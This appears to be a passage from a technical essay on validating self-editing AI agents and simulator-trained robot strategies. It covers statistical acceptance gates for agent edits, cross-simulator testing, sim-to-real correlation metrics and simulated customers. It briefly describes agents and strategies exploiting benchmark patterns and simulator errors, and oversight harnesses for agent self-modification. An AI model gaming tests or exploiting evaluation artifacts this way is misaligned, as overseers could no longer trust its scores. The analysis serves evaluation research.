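On spreadsheet tasks, the final score was 59.3% with these measures and 47.0% without them, and the document was less than half as long. On LiveMath, the final score was lower with the measures, at 30.2% compared with 36.4%. SkillOpt had repeatedly reinforced a rule about which kind of multiple-choice answer tends to be right, and the shorter document gave that rule less emphasis. The rule suited 92 of the 217 test questions. It seems to reflect a pattern in this test more than mathematical skill, so the lower score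 may not indicate weaker mathematical ability.

### Errors over a long run

SAGE's test limits the chance of accepting each worthless edit, but it does not control errors over the whole run. At a level of 0.05, a run that proposes 100 worthless edits could accept about five of them. If the tests were independent, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 99%. The usual rule is much worse, and would accept dozens if it compared each edit with a fresh run of the current document.

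PACE has the same limitation, although its test can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The test works like a betting game that starts with a stake of 1. The gate multiplies the stake by 1.5 for each win and by 0.5 for each regression, and accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row bring it to 25.6, while five wins and three regressions leave it at 0.95. The game is fair for a worthless edit, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the gate checks the stake.

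In ZayxShawn's main experiment, the agent began with one harmful instruction that an edit could remove. PACE accepted only that removal. With the usual rule, 30% to 42% of the accepted edits were worthless or harmful. When the harmful instruction was milder, PACE's caution led to a smaller gain, 14 points compared with 18 for the usual rule.

A gate can limit errors over a whole run by dividing one error budget among all its tests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each new edit a smaller share of the budget, so that the shares never add up to more than the total. For example, the k-th edit could get 0.05/(k(k + 1)). With a penalty of λ = 1 and no regressions, the first edit would need six wins, the tenth 12 and the hundredth 18. If the agent already solves 30 of 40 validation tasks, an edit can win at most ten, so the gate would soon reject everything. The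 paper acknowledges that its method may refuse edits indefinitely. ZayxShawn tried a different correction for repeated tests and found that it sometimes missed the one real improvement.

Small validation sets cause missed improvements even without a shared budget. On 40 tasks, an edit that fixes four and breaks none raises the score by ten points, but its p-value is 1/16, or 0.06, so a gate with a significance level of 0.05 rejects it. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* uses a level of 0.3 for this reason, and so accepts up to three in ten worthless edits. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports an agent that made the opposite choice, withdrawing its edits on most nights and keeping one only after five tests had clearly come out in its favor and none against it.

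These calculations don't account for overfitting from repeated use of the same validation tasks, and they treat each edit separately. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* found that performance declined as rules accumulated, even though each rule had passed its own check. A team can detect both problems by periodically comparing the whole document with an earlier saved version on tasks that no gate has used. If the earlier version does better, the team can go back to it.

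## Testing in varied and separate simulators

A strategy can pass every test in its own simulator and still depend on a quirk of that simulator, such as a peg being able to sink into the wall of a hole. If a team changes that quirk, the strategy should fail, while one that relies on real physics should keep working. Without using a real robot, the team can change parameters such as friction and delay, move the strategy to a different physics engine, or search for the conditions in which it breaks.

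### Randomized parameters in training and in testing

Domain randomization draws new values for a simulator's parameters throughout training, so one strategy has to work with all of them. *HIGenNTO* (2026), a method for teaching humanoid robots to handle objects, uses static friction between 0.3 and 1.6 for the robot, objects with one to four times their normal mass, and joint-position errors of up to 0.01 radians. Because every simulated robot has a different friction value, a strategy can't rely on it being exactly 0.8.

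The same kind of variation can serve as a test, but the test is weaker if it uses the same range as training. Suppose a robot trains with friction between 0.3 and 1.6, and its team tests it on 1,000 new draws from that range. The test can show whether the strategy fits only the particular draws used in training, which is the simulation optimization bias. It can't show what will happen on a wet floor with a friction of 0.2. The team could learn more by training on 0.5 to 1.2 and testing on 0.2 to 1.6.

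Testing a wide range also shows which parameters matter. Muratore and colleagues varied one parameter at a time in simulated balancing tasks, with 360 runs for each setting. Strategies trained with fixed parameters did worse than those trained with randomized parameters when ball mass, friction or delay differed from its normal value. Changing the radius of a motor gear made little difference to any of the strategies, so a team could spend less effort measuring that part.

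Randomization can only vary what a simulator contains. Shi distinguishes wrong parameter values, such as for a robot's mass, from effects the simulator leaves out, such as complex aerodynamics. Varying friction, for example, won't produce wind in a simulator that doesn't model air.

### Comparing a candidate with newly trained strategies

When a strategy scores badly in a new version of the simulator, the strategy may be overfitted or the version may just be difficult. Muratore and colleagues separate the two by training other strategies on the new versions and seeing how much better they do. Their method uses this comparison to decide when to stop training:

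1. Draw several versions of the simulator, five at first, and train a candidate on them.
2. Draw a new set of versions and train a reference strategy on it, starting from the candidate. Repeat this 20 times with different sets.
3. Run the candidate and each reference strategy on the versions that the reference trained on, with the same starting positions and noise. Record how much higher the reference scores.
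4. Compute a 95% upper confidence limit for the average difference. If it is no higher than a chosen threshold, accept the candidate. Otherwise train another candidate on more versions and repeat the comparison.

If the candidate scores 600 on a slippery version of the simulator and the reference strategy scores 610, the version is difficult. A reference score of 900 would instead show that the candidate could do much better. The test depends on well-trained reference strategies, because poorly trained ones make the candidate look better. It also requires a lot of simulation, since each round trains 21 strategies and only a fifth of the simulated experience goes into the candidate.

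Muratore and colleagues tried the method on two real robots. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its center, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. They set the thresholds at 50 and 60 points, a few percent of the highest possible score. They tested each strategy in 40 trials with the ball and 10 with the pole. Strategies trained with fixed parameters solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real robots they succeeded in two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Strategies trained with randomized parameters succeeded in most cases.

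These results are better evidence for randomization than for the stopping rule, because an earlier randomized method without the rule also transferred to the robots, and the experiments didn't compare accepted candidates with rejected ones. The rule assumes that reality lies within the randomized range. The gap between simulation and reality was larger for the pole, and Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was a worn plastic gear, which their simulator didn't model.

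### Moving a strategy to another engine

A second physics engine changes things that randomization usually leaves fixed, such as the method for calculating contact forces. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid robot to imitate 14 recorded motions. An attempt failed if the robot's average body position was ever more than half a meter off. The table shows the success rates for strategies moved between engines.

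| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Every strategy was nearly perfect in its own engine and much worse in others. Strategies transferred poorly even between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, which both come from Nvidia and use its PhysX software. Differences in settings may therefore explain many of the failures, so the results don't prove that the strategies exploited errors.

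Other engines agree much better. *UniLab* (2026) tested strategies from each of two engines in the other, running 100 episodes of each. The success rate stayed at 100% for walking, dancing and a wall flip, and dropped noticeably only for a shuttle run.

A second simulator is most useful when a failure in it reveals a specific mistake. *SKooP* (2026), a paper on training legged robots, reports such a failure involving rotor inertia, which is the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed. Isaac Gym sets it to zero by default, and the strategies trained successfully with that value, but the same value caused failure in MuJoCo. With a small positive value, the robot stayed up but followed turning commands less accurately. Randomizing friction and mass in Isaac Gym would not have revealed the problem, because rotor inertia would have stayed at zero.

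A result can also disappear in a second engine because it arose by chance in the first. *PhySA* (2026) tested a method for making humanoid robots move more smoothly. In a single MuJoCo run, it reduced joint acceleration by 59.5%. The reduction was 7.2% in a replication with three runs and 2.2% in Isaac, and neither figure was statistically significant. Someone who had gone straight from the first run to Isaac might have blamed the change of engine. A result is therefore worth repeating in the original engine before it is tested in another.

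Adapting a task to a second engine can remove the difficult part. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a strategy for grasping mugs from PhysX to another engine, Newton. The Newton test simplified the shapes of the finger pads and the mug handle, and used a standard lifting motion once the fingers made contact. It therefore tested whether the hand could reach and touch the handle, but gave little evidence that the grip would hold a real mug.

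Lei and colleagues also trained one strategy in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at the same time. It succeeded in 56% of attempts in MuJoCo, which it had never trained in, compared with 50% for the best strategy from a single engine. The advantage was larger on one motion, where the three-engine strategy succeeded in every attempt and the single-engine strategies, which had trained with randomized parameters, succeeded in 10%. But adding an engine doesn't always help. A strategy trained in both Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, slightly less than one trained in Genesis alone.

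All the strategies trained in several engines worked on a real robot, but Lei and colleagues did not try any strategy trained in a single engine on it for comparison. An engine used for training also can no longer serve as a separate check, so a team that trains in every engine it has is left with none for that purpose.

### Searching for conditions that break a strategy

Random tests can easily miss a rare combination of conditions. If a robot falls only when friction is in the lowest 5% of its range and delay is in the highest 5%, random tests will find the problem on average once in 400 tries. A search can find it sooner by starting from conditions in which the robot nearly falls and making them gradually worse.

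The search can exploit the simulator too, by finding failures that wouldn't occur in reality. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tried to avoid this by searching in two simulators at once. They tested three lane-keeping systems. The search changed the angles and lengths of road segments, ran each road in both simulators, and favored roads where the car strayed far from the center of the lane in both, and by a similar distance.

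To check the failures found by each search, the researchers ran a sample of the roads five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 70% of the failures from the two-simulator search were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searched each simulator separately and then combined the results, and 47% for a search in one simulator.

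This comparison favors the two-simulator search, because its failures needed confirmation in only one more simulator, while those from the single-simulator search needed it in two. Even when the car left its lane in both of the first two simulators, about 30% of failures didn't repeat consistently in the third.

Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a real defect, but they didn't test this on a car. Discarding the other failures is also risky, because if only one simulator models tires accurately, it may be the only one that shows a real skid.

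### Penalizing disagreement between models

Instead of testing a finished strategy, a team can change the search so that it avoids doubtful parts of the simulator. With learned simulators, a common way is a disagreement penalty like the one in Singh's audit of a walking robot. An ensemble (several models trained on the same data) makes the predictions, and the search maximizes

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

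where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a familiar movement has a predicted reward of 8 and a disagreement of 0.5, while an unusual one has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 3. With λ = 1, the search prefers the familiar movement, by 7.5 to 7.

If all the models make the same mistake about the unusual movement, their disagreement is zero and the movement wins by 10 to 7.5. Shared mistakes were one reason the uncertainty estimate in Singh's audit was far too small. A penalty can also reject a good strategy just because the data contain few examples like it.

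### Training a simulator against an adversary

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, look for exploitable errors and correct them. An adversary tries to find the strategy whose simulated and real values differ most, and training adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. If V(π) is the real value of strategy π and V′(π) its simulated value, the aim is to find the simulator that minimizes

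max over π of |V(π) − V′(π)|

A simulator can do well by this measure without predicting everything. For example, it can ignore static on a television in the background, because the static doesn't affect the value of any strategy. Ordinary training could waste much of the simulator's capacity on trying to predict the static.

Finding the worst strategy directly is too difficult, so Dann and colleagues instead reward an agent in the real environment for reaching situations where the simulator's next prediction is wrong. The simulator then trains on the data the agent has gathered, and the process repeats. They prove that the largest difference in value is at most a constant times the largest total prediction error that any strategy can collect. This reward is less selective than the original aim, and it could draw the agent to the television, since a simulator that ignores static predicts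 it badly.

The first experiments used five simulated control tasks. The initial data contained few examples of situations where small errors matter most, such as a foot touching the ground. In those situations, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. Overall error also fell in four tasks but rose in the fifth, from 0.055 to 0.076. Much of the improvement may have come from additional data, because the new method could collect more from the difficult situations while the ordinary simulators trained only on the initial data.

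A second experiment compared the methods more fairly. Both got a million steps in the real environment, and the ordinary method collected its data with an agent that was trying to do the task well. Dann and colleagues then trained new strategies entirely inside each finished simulator. Strategies from the adversarial method's simulators came close to the best possible real score on all four tasks, averaged over five runs, while those from the ordinary method's simulators failed on three.

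The "real environment" in this experiment was the MuJoCo simulator, where falls do no damage. A physical robot acting 50 times a second would take about five and a half hours to complete a million steps, and the method would deliberately send it into situations where nobody can predict what will happen.

### Carrying over a way of exploring

A simulator may be too inaccurate to produce a working solution but accurate enough to teach a robot how to explore. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, argue that exploring often needs less precision than solving a task. For example, hammering in a nail requires accurate blows, but a rough swing can still hit the nail and provide useful data.

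Their theoretical example works like a combination lock. A robot has to press one of two buttons, A or B, at each step, and pressing A 20 times in a row opens a door with a large reward behind it. The simulator leaves out the reward but is correct about everything else, so the best simulated strategy always presses B. Copying that strategy to reality will never reveal the mistake. Pressing buttons at random opens the door about once in a million attempts. A strategy trained in the simulator to visit every place opens it immediately, and the robot can then learn about the reward from real experience.

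Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, if the simulator is accurate enough, the number of real trials needed to learn this way grows as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially. The power in their theorem is 16, so the guarantee has little practical use and the experiments matter more.

Researchers tested the idea on a real robot arm that had to push a puck to the edge of a table. They trained 15 exploration strategies in a simulator with randomized friction, rewarding them for behaving differently from one another while still earning some reward for the task. The real arm then ran these strategies and learned a solution from the data. This method succeeded in all six runs. A strategy trained to solve the task in the same simulator, then trained further on the real arm, failed in all six of its runs. If the two methods were equally good, all six successes would go to the new method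 only about once in 900 times.

One test used a simulated hammering task with nail positions and stiffnesses well beyond the ranges used in training. The copied solution still improved with practice, but it improved more slowly than the method with exploration strategies and ended with a lower success rate.

Later work also uses a robot's own exploration to correct what it learned in simulation. Shi describes a 2025 method that chooses movements to reveal as much as possible about a robot's unknown parameters, then uses the results to correct the simulator. In *SimEX* (2026), an AI coding agent builds a toolbox for a robot in one simulator, then improves it through attempts in a second, separately built simulator that stands in for reality. At first the toolbox almost never worked in the second simulator. After repeated attempts, the agent averaged 85% on barcode-scanning tasks, while no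 competing method exceeded 18%.

To use these methods, a team must be able to tolerate failures during real practice. The methods also don't test the final strategy in simulation, because the robot learns part of it in reality.

### Errors that simulators share

Agreement between simulators is weak evidence if they make the same mistakes. Lei and colleagues prove that training in several engines reduces the reality gap, but their proof assumes that some mixture of the engines is closer to reality than any single engine. Suppose three engines behave as if friction were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A mixture can match a real value of 0.65, but if the real value is 0.4, every mixture is at least as far off as the best engine, and a strategy that works in all three may still cause slipping in live use.

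Shared errors can also come from the task description. Lei and colleagues' software gives every engine the same specification of the robot and makes the simulated scenes as similar as possible. This makes training easier, but a wrong mass in the specification will be wrong in every engine. A mistake in the reward will also carry over if all the engines use the same one.

Sorokin and colleagues' study used three driving simulators. Two of them, Udacity and Donkey, use the same game engine, Unity, and treat vehicles as rigid bodies. The third, BeamNG, lets vehicles deform, so agreement between BeamNG and either of the others is better evidence than agreement between Udacity and Donkey. Similarly, two groups of simulated customers may both be too patient if the language models playing them were trained on similar text.

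A second simulator helps more when it shares fewer errors with the first. Suppose half of the strategies that win a search depend on an error in the first simulator, and the other half are sound and pass a test in the second 90% of the time. If the second simulator shares 10% of those errors, 10% of the strategies that pass will depend on one. If it shares 60%, 40% of them will. Adding a third simulator with the same errors as the second won't lower that percentage.

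A second simulator is more useful if someone has compared it with the real machine. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) first trains a robot in IsaacLab, Nvidia's training software, and then trains a strategy to reproduce the behavior in a MuJoCo model that includes the robot's closed mechanical linkages. The researchers had already adjusted and checked this model against the hardware, and they report that strategies trained in it work reliably on the robot without further training. *Physical AI* warns that such a check holds only for the strategies and conditions it covered, so a team has to repeat it when either changes.

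## Measuring a simulator against reality

A team can test a simulator by running several strategies in simulation and in reality and comparing the results. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) did this with nine strategies for steering a small wheeled robot to a chosen point in a room, all trained in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three ways and scanned each arrangement to make a simulated copy. They then ran each strategy three times on the same 15 routes in the laboratory and in simulation, for 405 runs in each. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

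Under the contest's settings, nearly all the strategies reached almost every target in simulation, but their success on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. On a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of strategies in the wrong order.

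Much of the discrepancy came from collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it, while the real robot has bump sensors and stops when it touches something. Some strategies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding, and Habitat measured each slide as a straight line even where that line passed through a wall. Sliding also raised the scores of strategies that had trained with it switched off. One of them got 0.69 on the second score in simulation with sliding and 0.42 without it, compared with 0.44 on the real robot.

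With sliding switched off, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the second score. The number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 9 to 5.

Kadian and colleagues found this setting by testing 11 levels of random motor noise, each with sliding on and off, and keeping the combination with the highest correlation. They chose the combination and measured its correlation on the same nine strategies, so chance may have inflated the result. With only nine strategies, the 95% interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. The improvement is still credible because switching off sliding removed a known physical error. The best noise level was zero, which suggests that their noise model was wrong, since real motors have some noise. A team that tunes a simulator this way needs to measure the final correlation on strategies it didn't use for tuning.

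### Correlation and rank violation

Suppose n strategies have simulated scores S₁ to Sₙ and real scores R₁ to Rₙ, with averages S̄ and R̄. The ordinary correlation, called Pearson's, is

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the strategies' ranks instead of their scores. It treats every swap of two neighbors in the ranking alike, whether their real scores differ by one point or by forty.

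Mean maximum rank violation takes the size of the mistake into account. It came into use with SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot test scenes. For each pair of strategies, the violation is the difference between their real scores if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and zero if it doesn't. The measure takes the largest violation that involves each strategy and averages these over all n strategies:

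MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j), where V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| for a wrongly ordered pair and 0 otherwise

A value of zero means that the simulator ranks every pair correctly. Here is an invented example with three strategies and two simulators:

| | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Strategy B | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Strategy C | 30% | 40% | 50% |
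| Pearson's correlation | | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Simulator 1 swaps the order of A and B, whose real success rates differ by 10 points. The largest violations are 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C, which average 0.07. Simulator 2 swaps the order of B and C, which differ by 40 points, so its average is 0.27.

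But a search in Simulator 2 would return A, the best strategy, while a search in Simulator 1 would return B and lose 10 points. A team that plans to use only the winner should therefore also record how far the real score of the top simulated strategy falls below the best real score. The three measures also can't detect an error that is the same for every strategy.

### How well simulators ranked robots in 2026

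Some simulators tested in 2026 ranked strategies in nearly the same order as real trials did. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a world model that generates video. A strategy sends movements to the world model, which returns the next camera images, and a language model grades the resulting video from 0 to 5. The strategies tested were eight existing robot models already ranked on a leaderboard of real trials. Over 4,186 generated videos, the grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. The test took about 100 hours on one graphics processor. The correlation was lower with fewer trials, so a smaller simulated test would have been less reliable.

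A simulator can correlate strongly with reality and still give wrong success rates. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) built a simulated copy of a workspace from a short video and compared three strategies on two tasks. The rank violation was zero and the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, but nearly all the simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low. Another learned simulator, described in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026), also correlated strongly with reality, but its scores were slightly too high on three of four tasks. Either simulator could help a team choose between two strategies, but the team would have to correct the error before using it to check whether a strategy meets a validation gate that requires 95% success.

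These studies compared few strategies, so a simulator could rank them well by chance. If it ranked three strategies at random, it would get the order right one time in six. With five strategies, a random order has a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with the real one about 12% of the time.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using the same five robot models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It used 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials on nine tasks. The trials varied the lighting and image quality, the scene layout, the instruction's wording, and the objects. The table averages the results over these kinds of change.

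| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson's correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER (no trials with new objects) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

The averages hide large differences between test conditions. VLA-Arena ranked the five models perfectly when the instructions changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the lighting and image quality changed. A team choosing a model for a dim warehouse would learn little from its average score.

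REALM also came closest to reproducing which changes hurt the models most. On the real robots, new objects caused the largest drop in success, followed by new layouts, and REALM showed the same order. Three simulators are too few to establish that matching the failures produces a better ranking, but comparing failures is still useful. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) records the stage at which each trial stops. Suppose a strategy succeeds half the time both in simulation and in reality, but it fails by missing grasps in simulation and by dropping objects in reality. The success rates agree only by coincidence, and a better gripper could change one rate more than the other.

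The same paper treats a simulated score as consistent with reality if the 95% interval for the difference between the simulated and real scores, based on 20 trials of each, includes zero. This test is easy to pass. If each trial either succeeds or fails, and about half succeed, the interval extends roughly 31 percentage points either way, so a 25-point error could count as consistent.

Repairing physical errors can still make a large difference. In a parallel to the sliding case, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) tested five models in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, and on a real two-armed robot. The model that RoboTwin ranked first came fourth on the robot, and the rank correlation was 0.40. Repairing errors in simulated contact raised the correlation to 0.97. Some luck was probably involved, because the best four models succeeded in 20 to 24 of 30 real trials,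 close enough for chance to change their order. The weakest model, with 10 successes, came last before and after the repair.

*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) found that simulation picked the better of two strategies in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the first strategy had a success rate of 40% in reality and 37.5% in simulation, while the second had 35% in reality and 73.75% in simulation. The rank violation for this mistake is only five points because the real success rates were so close. But the simulator overestimated the second strategy's success rate by almost 39 points, which could matter a lot when comparing it with a third strategy.

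*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, November 2026) examined LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. On some of its tasks, the target object starts in exactly the same place in all 50 standard trials. Two models both succeeded in about 98% of the standard trials. When the researchers moved the target 4 to 12 centimeters, to places where a separate model usually succeeded, one of the two still succeeded in 89.5% of trials and the other in only 22.1%.

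Moving the objects revealed a weakness that the standard score had hidden, but it didn't clearly improve predictions of how real robots would rank, even though objects also move around in reality. Ide and colleagues compared both kinds of score with real robot rankings, using a different simulator. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.60 for both, which corresponds to 80% of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. The rank violations were also close, at 0.064 and 0.056.

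### Whether the correlation survives a search

The high correlations in the video and workspace studies come from strategies that had not trained in the simulator under test. Jeon and colleagues used existing models, and the strategies in the other two studies had learned from real demonstrations, so none could have learned the simulator's errors. A search inside the simulator can learn them, and this model exploitation can then reverse the ranking, as Singh's audit of the ANYmal D simulator suggests. All nine navigation strategies had trained in Habitat, and the correlation for success was 0.18 until Kadian and colleagues switched off sliding.

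Training in the simulator can also raise the correlation. In *A Practical Recipe*, a small amount of extra training in REALM raised the five models' average rank correlation with reality from 0.70 to 0.875. A plausible reason is that the simulator's unfamiliar images and controls had handicapped some models more than others, and the extra training reduced this handicap. But the models learned by imitating demonstrations, which is less likely to exploit simulator errors than searching for the highest score. The paper also warns that too much of this training can fit a model to fixed movements and hide how poorly it handles new situations.

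Ide and colleagues trained a strong robot model further on scripted demonstrations of one LIBERO task. Its score in the standard trials stayed at 100%, but its success with moved objects fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. When they used the benchmark's own human demonstrations instead, the loss was much smaller, averaging 6.6 points over ten tasks. The experiment shows that a strategy can change greatly while its standard simulated score stays the same, in which case an old correlation between that score and real performance may no longer hold. Both scores came from simulation, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened on a robot.

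The correlation between simulated and real success rates usually falls as a search narrows its candidates, even if the search doesn't exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose those errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and are unrelated to a strategy's quality. If the strategies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation is 25/√(25² + 5²) = 0.98. Late in the search, the remaining candidates' real success rates may have a standard deviation of only 3 points, which lowers the correlation to 3/√(3² + 5²) = 0.51 with the same simulator.

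A team should include strategies from its own search in the comparison, ideally some from the early rounds and several from the final one. If the late strategies have much larger reality gaps than the early ones, the search is probably exploiting the simulator.

### SureSim: correcting simulated scores with real trials

Ranking strategies requires real tests of several of them. To estimate how well one finished strategy will do, a team can combine a few real trials of it with many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their method for this SureSim. It works as follows:

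1. Draw situations at random from those the robot will face, such as different objects in different positions.
2. Build a simulated copy of each situation and run the strategy in all the copies.
3. Pick some of the situations at random and run the strategy there on the real robot as well. These are the paired trials.
4. In each pair, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average of these differences is the correcting term.
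5. Average the simulated scores and add the correcting term. The result estimates the real score.
6. Calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the simulated scores and the differences.

The estimate is right on average, no matter how wrong the simulator is. If the simulator makes the strategy look 15 points too good, the correcting term averages −15 points. The interval is valid even for small samples and requires only that scores have a known minimum and maximum. Choosing the real trials at random is essential, because if a team ran them only in easy situations, the correcting term could be far off for difficult ones.

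Badithela and colleagues tested two strategies on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. Real trials from the same starting point can end differently, so they ran 20 simulations for each real trial, shifting the starting positions slightly, and averaged the results. One strategy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. Across objects, the correlation between its simulated and real scores was 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more tested only in simulation, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16.

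That reduction cut the number of real trials needed by more than 25%, so 60 trials were as informative as about 80 would otherwise have been. For the second strategy, which had a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. When the researchers removed one of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05, and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. The robot usually succeeded from the other three positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the few differences that were left.

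More simulated trials reduce uncertainty only up to a point, because the correcting term comes from the paired trials alone. The experiment also departed from the theory by taking its extra simulated objects from existing libraries, not from the same source as the real ones. The researchers removed objects with no real counterpart, but if the rest were easier or harder than the real objects, the estimate would be biased.

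### An example with 40 paired trials

Suppose a team runs 40 paired trials and 400 extra simulations. The strategy succeeds in 80% of the simulations, both in the pairs and in the extra ones, and in 65% of the real trials. The correcting term is 0.65 − 0.80 = −0.15, and the estimate is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. The same totals can come from very different pairs:

| Result of the pair | Mismatches in one direction | Mismatches in both directions |
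|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 26 | 20 |
| Success only in simulation | 6 | 12 |
| Success only in reality | 0 | 6 |
| Failure in both | 8 | 2 |

Without simulation, the standard error of the real success rate is √(0.65 × 0.35/40) = 0.075. With SureSim's simpler version, which averages only the extra simulations in step 5, it is approximately

SE = √(variance of the differences/40 + variance of the simulated scores/400)

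The simulated scores have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1, so the variance of the differences is the share of mismatched pairs minus the square of the average difference. In the first column, 15% of the pairs don't match, and the variance of the differences is 0.15 − 0.15² = 0.1275. The standard error is √(0.1275/40 + 0.16/400) = 0.060. Without the simulator, it would take about 63 real trials to reach that precision.

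In the second column, 45% of the pairs don't match, 30% in one direction and 15% in the other. The variance is 0.45 − 0.15² = 0.4275 and the standard error is 0.105. The approximate 95% interval runs from 44% to 86%, compared with 50% to 80% for the real trials alone, so using the simulator makes the estimate less precise.

The 15-point average error is the same in both columns, so it can't explain the difference. Simulation is useful when it predicts which individual trials will fail. A simulator with the right average, 65%, but results unrelated to the real ones would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.109. Badithela and colleagues offer a cautious version that combines SureSim's interval with one from the real trials alone, which limits the loss when the simulator is uninformative. More simulations are worth running only if the differences between paired real and simulated scores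 vary less than the real scores, which a team can check after the paired trials.

Because the paired trials use the strategy under test, the correction also covers successes that depend on a simulator artifact. It applies only to that strategy, so if the team searches again and selects a different one, it needs new paired trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI for physical tasks, recommends that every report of simulated results state whether paired real trials exist and how many.

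### Simulated customers and real people

Simulated people also need to be tested against reality. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulators that predict text, including web pages, terminal output and a user's next reply. Researchers can check a predicted web page against the real site, but no single reply from a customer is correct, so they have to compare whole simulated conversations with real ones.

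*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulated customers with 451 recruited people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps customers of an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. Together, the recruits played that role on all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

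The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than with people. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o playing the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
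| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once. One might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, whereas a person might give only a first name and say they want to return something. The agent then has to ask for the missing details and find the right order, and it can go wrong at either step. When the agent made a mistake, people sometimes complained or accused it of being unreasonable. Simulated customers more often stayed polite and tried another approach, which gave the agent an easy second chance.

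These differences plausibly explain the higher success rates, but Zhou and colleagues did not change one behavior at a time to measure its contribution. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or play roles produced lower success rates than people did, which the researchers attribute to poor instruction following rather than greater realism. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

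Listing the differences between simulated and real customers is easier than removing them. On 50 tasks, the researchers gave a model instructions based on their findings. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index, and its success rates matched people's less closely. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers either.

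The benchmark's automatic score checks whether the final database matches an expected result. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Replacing simulated customers with real ones therefore doesn't make the score a good measure of what customers want.

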